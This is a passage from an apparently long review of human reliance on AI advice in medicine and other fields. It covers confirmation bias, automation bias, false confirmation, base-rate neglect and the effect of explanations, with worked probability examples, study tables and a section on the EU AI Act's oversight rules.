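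P(right | they agree) = (h + a − 1 + w) / (h + a − 1 + 2w)

| Both wrong | They agree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 62% | 90% |
| 12% | 74% | 84% |
| 20% (the doctor makes all the AI's errors too) | 90% | 78% |

In the last row, agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only from 70% to 78%. That is slightly below the AI's usual accuracy of 80%, because all of the AI's errors fall in cases where the doctor agrees with it. Disagreement would be far more useful here, since the AI is right every time the two differ.

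Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because two people who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. If there are three options and errors are split evenly between the two wrong ones, the 90% in the first row becomes 95%.

A doctor and an AI are more likely to make the same error when the same thing misleads both, such as a badly stained slide, than when their errors have different causes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes two errors that should often push diagnoses in opposite directions. People tend to neglect base rates, which can lead them to diagnose a rare disease too often. An AI trained on few examples of the disease tends to favour the common outcome, and so diagnoses the disease too rarely. If both conclude that a patient has the disease, their agreement is good evidence for the diagnosis.

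People seem to prefer less useful advisers. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not human-like. Research on human advice shows the same weakness. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe findings that people gain confidence from a "spurious consensus" of redundant opinions and discount independent opinions that conflict with one another.

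A language model's advice can depend on the user's own judgment if the user states it earlier in the conversation. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians consulted an AI before giving their own diagnoses, while others gave theirs first and the AI then responded. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second. Much of the agreement in the second group therefore came from the clinicians' own input. Yet 97% of that group said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, compared with 96% of the group whose AI answered first.

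### Trusting a system that agrees

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) studied mental-health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide how urgently they need care. Participants read descriptions of patients, made an initial diagnosis and then saw recommendations from a mock AI system. They trusted a recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

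The police officers in *'Just like I thought'* responded in much the same way. They followed AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment, and explanations had no effect on how much they trusted the recommendations. According to the researchers, this means officers may correct a faulty system, but it also makes a fair system less likely to correct an officer's bias.

Agreement with a person's own judgment is evidence about the system's quality, so neither result is enough to show that people reason badly. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. She thinks a new AI is equally likely to be good (90% accurate) or useless (50% accurate), with errors independent of hers. A good system would agree with her in 74% of cases and a useless one in 50%. A single agreement should therefore raise her probability that the system is good from 50% to 60%, and a disagreement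 should lower it to 34%. For a clinician who is right 95% of the time, a disagreement should lower it to 22%. Real experts should be more sceptical of a system that contradicts them, as Bashkirova and Krpan found.

The same reasoning becomes an error when people overrate themselves. If the clinician believes she is right 80% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, a disagreement should lower the probability only to 46%. She would dismiss the system too quickly, even though she is the person who most needs it. Bashkirova and Krpan measured the expertise that participants claimed, which may not match their accuracy.

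People who prefer advice that matches their own judgment can evidently still accept conflicting advice when it is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those cases, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were correct. Professors accepted it less often than senior residents did (66% against 84%).

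### Pathologists whose first estimate was wrong

A recommendation can reinforce a person's wrong judgment when it is wrong in the same way. Researchers call this false confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues looked for it in numerical estimates, using the tumour-cell experiment described earlier. The 2024 paper and the 2026 paper on anchoring analyse the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

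The first analysis covered cases in which the final estimate was more than five points off, and in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's prediction, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the prediction. Experts therefore finished closer to the AI's prediction when it was closer to their wrong first estimate.

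Someone with no confirmation bias would produce this pattern. An expert who always moves 40% of the way towards the AI will finish 6 points from a prediction that was 10 points away, and 18 points from one that was 30 points away, which gives a coefficient of 0.6. Rosbach and colleagues recognise this problem, so they ran a second analysis to see whether the experts gave more weight to predictions close to their own estimates.

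They compared 78 cases in which the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's wrong first estimate with 139 in which it was further away.

| | AI close to first estimate | AI far from first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression weight on own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Regression weight on AI prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence in final estimate (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

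The experts seem to have given the AI more weight when its prediction was close to their own first estimate, but several features of the analysis weaken this conclusion. The "close" group had to meet extra conditions, including that the AI was wrong and that the final estimate erred in the same direction, which excluded cases where an expert avoided the shared error. When two numbers are close together, it is also hard to determine by regression which of them influenced a third. Similarly, an expert who first says 40, sees a prediction of 44 and then rereads the image as 47 without relying on the prediction still gets a normalised weight of 0.7.

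Discounting distant predictions may also have been sensible, given how badly the AI did on about half the images. A prediction far from an experienced pathologist's estimate was more likely to be one of the system's failures. The confidence comparison covers only the final ratings, so the experts may already have been more confident about the images in the "close" group before they saw any prediction.

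Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, although earlier findings were mixed. Criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, but a study of software testers found no significant increase in tests designed to confirm that a program works. In the pathology experiment, the coefficient from the first analysis fell from 0.65 without a countdown to 0.56 with one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to weaken the bias, perhaps because the experts began to follow the AI's advice whether or not it matched their own judgment. However, they do not report a test of the difference between the two coefficients.

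A simpler explanation is that the weaker link is another measure of greater reliance on the AI under time pressure, which the anchoring analysis also found. If an expert moves a fixed share of the way towards the AI, a coefficient of 0.65 means a weight of 0.35 on the AI, and 0.56 means a weight of 0.44. The weaker link would then not be evidence for or against confirmation bias.

### Errors that both sides make

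False confirmation is easier to count when diagnoses are yes/no. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) divides the errors of a doctor working with an AI into three types. In a true conflict error, a doctor who is wrong ignores correct advice. In a false conflict error, a doctor who was right accepts wrong advice. In a false confirmation error, the doctor and the AI are both wrong, and the doctor keeps the original diagnosis.

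He asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children. They first made each diagnosis alone, then could revise it after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after seeing an explanation. They made 330 diagnoses and described their reasoning aloud. False confirmation accounted for over two-thirds of all errors. In these cases, physicians appeared to trust the AI blindly, with or without an explanation, and did not look for further information.

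That share is striking, but a high share can mean that the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes, or that the doctor handles disagreements well. Take the earlier doctor and AI, who are right 70% and 80% of the time and are both wrong in 6 cases out of 100. If the doctor always follows the AI, 6 of the 20 errors (30%) will be false confirmations. If the doctor resolves every disagreement correctly, only the 6 shared errors will remain, so all the errors will be false confirmations.

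In a false confirmation, the doctor was wrong before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI did harm only if the doctor would otherwise have caught the error, perhaps by ordering a test or asking a colleague. The interviews make this plausible, since physicians stopped looking once the AI's answer matched their own. Measuring the harm would require a comparison group that reconsidered the same cases without the AI.

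The finding matters for Kempt and Nagel's proposal to accept an AI's second medical opinion unless it diverges significantly from the first physician's. *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, responds that nobody would then review the cases in which the AI and the physician agreed but were both wrong. But reviewing every agreement would use up most of the time the AI saved, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would adjust the amount of checking to the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the system.

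Rosenbacke found a similar pattern when reanalysing a larger dataset of 4,512 diagnoses by 109 clinicians who worked with an AI to identify melanoma. False conflict errors increased significantly and cancelled most of the gains from correct advice, especially among the most experienced clinicians. A large proportion of errors were false confirmations that nobody had noticed.

A bachelor's thesis by Victor Rosenbacke (2026), *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, examined 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, possibly from overlapping data. Dermatologists rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed, whether it was right or wrong, and often revised when it disagreed. Even the best-performing quarter did not reliably detect errors they shared with the AI. This is unsurprising, because dermatologists can see whether the AI agrees with them but not whether it is correct, so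 agreement gives them no sign that anything needs checking.

However, clinicians sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agrees with it. In the study of ear images, 46 correct first diagnoses became wrong after clinicians saw the AI's output, and in 33 of these the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. The AI probably did not cause those 33 reversals, so they give a rough background rate for such changes.

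### Judging an explanation by what one expected

When a person and an AI system make the same error, an explanation could help by showing the person that the system reached its answer for a bad reason. This works only if people are willing to treat the explanation as evidence against their own view. In an experiment by Wysocki and colleagues, summarised by Rosbach and colleagues, clinicians had to decide whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions, but did not give up those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

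People may also judge the quality of an explanation by whether it matches what they expected. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed it in themselves while preparing an experiment. When a method for explaining a language model highlighted the words they would have highlighted, they thought the explanation was good, and otherwise they felt disappointed.

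In the experiment, 136 people read short texts, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Some participants saw words that a mathematical method had picked out as important to the model's answer. Others saw either words that people had highlighted in an earlier part of the study or prose explanations. Control groups saw no explanation. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

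Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. They also rated the human highlights higher in quality than those from one of the two machine methods, but only when the answer was correct. Better ratings did not bring better judgments, since participants with no explanation did about as well as those with the best explanations. Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (correlation −0.38). This is partly a result of the test's design, because anyone who trusts the AI will do badly when half its answers are wrong.

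Pafla and colleagues take the preference for human highlights as a sign that people look for the words they would have chosen. They did not ask participants which words those were, so the experiment doesn't test the idea directly. People may have liked the human highlights because those highlights located the relevant sentence better. A direct test would have participants mark the text themselves and then rate explanations that matched their marks or differed from them, for both right and wrong answers.

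If the bias exists, it produces false confirmation one step earlier. Suppose a reader and an AI both pick the wrong date from a paragraph because it appears next to a name mentioned in the question. The AI's explanation will highlight the name and the date. The reader will find it convincing because they relied on the same words to reach the same wrong answer.

Wishes, as well as beliefs, can affect these judgments. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future behaviour as investors. Those who received favourable predictions rated them as more valid, reliable and useful than those who received unfavourable ones did. Favouring a welcome prediction differs from favouring one that matches a prior judgment, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. For example, a patient who hopes a rash is harmless will often have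 already concluded that it is.

Confirmation bias can also build up over a long exchange with an AI. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) measure it separately for individual pieces of information and for a person's overall belief. Their preliminary results show a strong bias that persists in overall belief.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

A prior judgment may be a belief about a person's group rather than about the individual case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study decisions in public administration, use the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it fits a stereotype and resist it when it does not.

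Selective adherence could produce biased decisions even when the AI recommends both groups equally often. For example, 100 jobs might each have two equally qualified applicants, one from group A and one from group B. The AI recommends the applicant from A for 50 jobs and the applicant from B for the other 50. If a manager accepts 80% of the recommendations for A and 60% of those for B, group A gets 60 of the 100 jobs: 40 from accepted recommendations for A and 20 from rejected recommendations for B.

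To detect confirmation bias, researchers must compare how often people accept advice that matches their prior judgment with how often they accept advice that contradicts it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the system's racial biases, even moderate ones. This alone isn't evidence of confirmation bias, because people with no stereotypes of their own would show the same pattern if they were equally likely to follow every recommendation.

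### A self-diagnosis experiment with two voices

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested whether the sound of an AI's voice changes how people respond when the AI confirms or contradicts their judgment. They had 81 people, most of them under 35, read eight descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each one, participants chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to the AI's recommendation and a short explanation, and then chose and rated again. The researchers scripted the AI to agree with four of each person's choices and contradict the other four. The AI spoke in either an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, or a flat, machine-like one.

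| After the AI's recommendation | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The voice made no significant difference to any of these results, although participants rated the expressive voice as warmer and more trustworthy. The experiment could rule out a large effect of voice on confidence, but not on changes of diagnosis, because hardly anyone changed a diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Participants found both voices fairly artificial, so a more human-sounding voice might still have an effect.

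People have little reason to change an answer when the AI agrees with it, so the difference in revisions is not evidence of confirmation bias. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues base their case mainly on changes in confidence. They argue that someone who responded equally to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence when the AI contradicted them as they gained when it agreed.

That argument does not account for people who switch diagnoses. Suppose someone gives their chosen diagnosis a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each, and believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, with its errors split equally between the wrong options. If the AI agrees, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 92%. If it names one of the others, they should switch to that diagnosis with 67% confidence. Even without bias, then, their confidence in the diagnosis they hold rises by 32 percentage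 points when the AI agrees and by 7 when it disagrees. Participants who switched did report slightly more confidence in their new diagnosis than in their old one, by 0.24 points.

The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it provide better evidence for the researchers' view. They lost only 0.36 points of confidence, far less than people gained when the AI confirmed their diagnosis. But these participants were probably the ones who trusted the AI least or had been surest of their choice, whereas the gain after confirmation is an average over everyone.

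An older experiment that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite comes closer to isolating the bias. People could adjust a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's judgment. They took account of how strong the partner's opinion was when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. A rational person would take account of it in both cases.

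## Automation bias and unchecked machine output

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Unlike confirmation bias, it can arise when a person has made no prior judgment. For example, a pharmacist might review prescriptions with a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations. If the program warns about a harmless combination and she cancels the prescription without looking it up, she makes an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. If she dispenses a dangerous combination because the program gave no warning, she makes an error of omission, which means missing a problem the machine did not flag.

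Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, count an error of commission only if the person acted without verifying the output against other information. By this definition, a pharmacist who looks up a flagged drug combination, finds the evidence unclear and follows the incorrect warning has made a mistake but not an error of commission. An experiment that records only final answers cannot show whether a mistake was an error of commission.

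Errors of omission are harder to detect. The pharmacist might have missed the dangerous combination even without the program, so only a comparison with people working unaided can show that the missing warning made a difference. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied wrong advice and missing advice from a system that had always worked until then. They link the first to automation bias and the second to complacency, which means monitoring the machine too little. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably because researchers disagree about whether they describe separate phenomena.

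### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of these pilots, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. Since a quarter of pilots made the mistake without automated advice, the advice accounts for about two-thirds of the wrong shutdowns among pilots who received it.

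Later estimates from healthcare are smaller. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers and found the effect in several fields of research. In the studies that measured it, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Wrong advice also raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%, whereas the risk tripled in the engine fire. The 26% is a relative increase, so a clinician who would err in 20 of 100 cases alone would err in about 25 with wrong advice.

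Like the pathologists' 7%, the 6% to 11% is a share of all cases. Suppose the advice is wrong in 20% of cases, and a clinician working alone would be right in 70% of those. Wrong advice could then replace her correct judgment in only 14% of all cases. If it does so in 6% of all cases, it misleads her in 43% of the cases where it could.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time and attention, and people tend to avoid mental work when an acceptable answer is already on the screen. *Black Box Warning* cites Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. If people make these errors to save effort, errors of both kinds should become more common when checking or correcting takes more work, and less common when accuracy is better rewarded.

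People may also fail to check a machine's output because their attention is elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that operators become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. If so, the pharmacist should miss the most when the phone is ringing and a queue is forming, and do well with one prescription in a quiet room. However, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Romeo and Conti, found automation bias even in people with a single task. It concluded that mental load matters more than the number of tasks, and that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify.

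People may instead look at the contrary evidence and defer anyway, because they believe the machine is more likely to be right. Giving them more time would then help little. Their errors should depend on the machine's reputation and its recent run of success. Romeo and Conti call the result a paradox, because people trust a more accurate system more and so scrutinize it less. Some of this reduced scrutiny is sensible. If checking an output takes a minute, a person finds an error about every 10 minutes with a system that is wrong one time in 10, but only about every 17 hours with one that is wrong one time in 1,000.

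People may also feel that they are no longer responsible for the outcome. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports that Enrico Coiera and Mosier and Skitka suggested that people hand over responsibility along with the task, and become less vigilant than they would be alone. If so, telling the pharmacist that she will have to justify each decision should reduce her errors even if her workload and her opinion of the program stay the same. She should also become less careful when a trusted colleague has already checked the prescription. Goddard and colleagues list emphasizing accountability among the measures that can reduce the bias. This fits the explanation, though accountability also gives people a reason to make more effort.

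### Correcting an AI's labels

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several of these predictions on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, with a claim about the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year "according to the AI", and had to judge whether the claim was correct. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and planted realistic errors, such as a figure from the wrong year. They varied three things at random:

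- Some workers who marked a claim as wrong had to type in the correct value, while others only had to mark it.
- The first three claims were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

The measurements came from the last seven tables, where four claims were wrong and three were right.

Workers who had to type in a correct value marked fewer claims as wrong. They missed more of the AI's errors, as the effort account predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct claims. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in a regression with other factors. Beck and colleagues describe the requirement as reducing engagement. It could also have made people more careful, since someone looking for the right value in the table may find that the AI had already given it.

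The bonus made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence against the effort account, because a worker with an average chance of winning could expect just 7.5 pence from it. Early mistakes by the AI also didn't change how workers treated its later claims. If they relied on the AI because they believed in it, three errors in a row should have made them more cautious, but some may not have noticed the errors.

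Attitudes to AI were more clearly associated with performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics found more errors but also rejected more correct claims.

The sceptics had an advantage because four of the seven claims were wrong. A worker who rejected every claim would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every claim would have scored 43%. If scepticism made someone reject an extra 10% of wrong claims and an extra 10% of right ones, their accuracy would rise by about 1.4 percentage points in this experiment but fall by 8 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The finding that sceptics make better reviewers may therefore not hold for a system that is usually right.

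Knowledge seems to have mattered more than any of this. Workers caught 82% of claims with mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules explained in the tutorial. No group judged the tables without the AI's claims, so the experiment cannot show how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias rather than the difficulty of the task.

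### Doctors given wrong advice

Expertise offers some protection against automation bias, according to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

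| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls of 37 to 60 points combine two effects, because right suggestions probably helped the radiologists while wrong ones misled them. Their unaided scores would presumably lie between the two columns. The opening run also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. By the usual rule for estimating a rate from a short run, someone who knew nothing about its accuracy and then saw it get ten out of ten right should expect it to be right about 92% of the time. It was right on only 70% of the remaining mammograms.

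Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that Qazi, Ali and colleagues had registered in advance in *Trust or Verify?* (2025). All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses or other resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the AI's advice on three of the six cases.

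Three blinded physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater among those who read the flawed advice.

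The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice may have been misled, or they may have missed the help that the other group received. The trial also had no group that had not taken the course, so the training may have reduced the damage without eliminating it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians in Spain and virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden.

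So about 70% of the matches with a visible error might have happened anyway, because the physician and the AI found the same wrong diagnosis plausible. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The physicians were also more likely to include the correct diagnosis among up to three answers with the assistant's help (74.6%, against 62.3% without it). The study's list of affiliations includes the company that makes the assistant.

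People can accept advice that they have begun to doubt. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. The dermatologists were judging images in their own field, so they may have been better able to check the advice or more confident that they did not need it.

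### What 35 experiments have in common

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 peer-reviewed experiments, published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that misplaced trust and limited attention only partly explain why people rely on AI. Reliance also depends on professional expertise, knowledge of AI, thinking style, how trust has developed over time, and how hard the output is to verify. Putting more effort into verification made people less complacent about wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti favour designs that get people to check the output themselves.

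This is consistent with the finding that people correct less when correcting is laborious. Effort spent examining a case can expose an error, but people are less likely to report the error if doing so creates more work for them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's claims and another supply the corrections.

The review's selection rules limit how widely its conclusions apply. Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, where much research on human-computer interaction appears. They also searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which researchers who found that people rely on AI too little may not have used.

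### When most alarms are false

A person who knows how accurate a system is can still rely on it too much if they ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, 5% of whom have a disease. It detects 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 45 | 5 | 50 |
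| Does not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are right. A doctor who knows that the tool is "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged patient is 90% likely to be ill has neglected the base rate, the frequency of the disease among the people tested. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives an example from breast cancer screening, where a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right about 7% of the women it flags, because only 1% of those screened have cancer. Physicians asked how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer often give the sensitivity instead.

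Rastogi and colleagues model base-rate neglect as an exponent below 1 on the prior odds. Here the prior odds of disease are 1:19, and a flag multiplies them by 9, which gives 9:19. A doctor who ignores the prior altogether gets 9:1. Once the exponent falls below about 0.75, the doctor judges a flagged patient "probably ill" instead of "probably healthy", so even partial neglect of the base rate can lead to the wrong conclusion.

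A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If the doctor treats every flagged patient as ill, she raises 95 false alarms and finds 45 people who need treatment. That is worthwhile if missing a patient is more than about 2.1 times (95/45) as bad as a false alarm. The mistake is treating the flag as a diagnosis rather than as a reason for a second test.

The same table shows why errors of omission are so easy to make. Only 5 of the 860 people without a flag are ill, so a doctor who re-examined them all would see an average of 172 people for each missed case. Relying on the absence of a flag is reasonable for almost all of these people, and nothing marks out the five who are ill.

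### A tool that overdiagnoses a rare disease

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examined what happens when the AI also gets the base rate wrong. The 46 participants used lists of symptoms to choose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers had told them that colds are the most common of the three and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each participant worked with two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue cases. For each tool, the researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect recommendations.

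Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the unbalanced tool raised them by about 58%. Participants' first answers, given before they saw the tool's advice on a case, also shifted over the course of the trials, toward dengue with the unbalanced tool and away from it with the balanced one. The researchers conclude that the tool's bias and the participants' own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. They added the analysis of change over time after registering their plans, so it is exploratory.

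Yet most participants resisted the unbalanced tool. When their first answer was wrong and the tool's recommendation was right, they switched to the right answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. They also kept a correct answer more often when the unbalanced tool was wrong (75%) than when the balanced tool was wrong (58%). The researchers suggest that people noticed the unbalanced tool's bias toward dengue and began ignoring its recommendations, even when they were right.

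Some of the apparent aversion may instead have been correct use of the base rate, because the cases did not match the base rates that participants had read about. The three diseases were equally common with the balanced tool, and dengue was overrepresented with the unbalanced one. Someone who took the rarity of dengue seriously would have rejected most recommendations of dengue, and the researchers would have scored those rejections as underreliance whenever the case was labelled dengue.

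### Errors that outlast the advice

People may keep making an AI tool's errors after they stop using it. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which reports three experiments with a simulated medical classification task. Some participants had help from an AI that made systematic errors, and others worked alone. Those with the AI copied its errors and continued to make them when they later did the task without it.

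At that stage, the participants could not have been accepting recommendations to save effort, because they received none. They seem to have learned the AI's way of classifying. People who are new to a task and never see the right answers will naturally learn from a system presented as competent, and doing so does not necessarily mean they checked its output carelessly. Experienced doctors have other knowledge to compare with the system's pattern, so the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. Where it does occur, withdrawing a faulty system is not enough to remove the bias its users have inherited, and researchers have begun to test ways to counter it.

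Inherited errors also make an AI system's faults harder to find. If a hospital compares the AI's output with the judgments of doctors who have used it for years, the two may agree closely because the doctors have come to make the same mistakes.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations for people's decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent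 people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

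Romeo and Conti cite Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich, who draw on law and psychology to argue that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions people make with machines. The evidence gives this criticism some support. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse with flawed advice than their colleagues did with sound advice, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. The separate checks for biometric matches are more demanding, but they apply only once the system has proposed a match, so nobody has anything to verify or override when it misses one.

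## How adding an explanation changes acceptance

A recommendation can change a decision with or without an explanation. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see both with people who see only the recommendation, and measure acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately.

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and people who see only its recommendations accept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. By the accuracy identity, their decisions are right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 82%, of cases. With an explanation added, people accept 95% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is also 82%. Acceptance rises from 82% to 90%, but accuracy stays the same because, in every 100 cases, people accept four more right recommendations and four more wrong ones.

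If p is the AI's accuracy, the effect of an explanation on yes/no decisions is

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

If an AI is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people accept its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 6 points. A gain in accuracy may therefore mean only that people are following a good system more often.

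### Explanations from an AI that outperforms its users

Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations has this weakness. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. In these studies, the AI would have done better still without the people. Three of their examples show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
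|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

An explanation could help in these tasks just by being persuasive, so such studies can't show whether explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) separated the effect of an AI's predictions from the effect of explaining them by comparing people who had no AI, people who saw its predictions, and people who saw the predictions with explanations. They worked on one of two datasets, census records or COMPAS, a collection of criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. On the census data, both groups with the AI were more accurate than the group without it (p < 0.01 for predictions alone, p < 0.001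 for predictions with explanations), but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the COMPAS data, neither the predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference.

### Equally accurate people and AI

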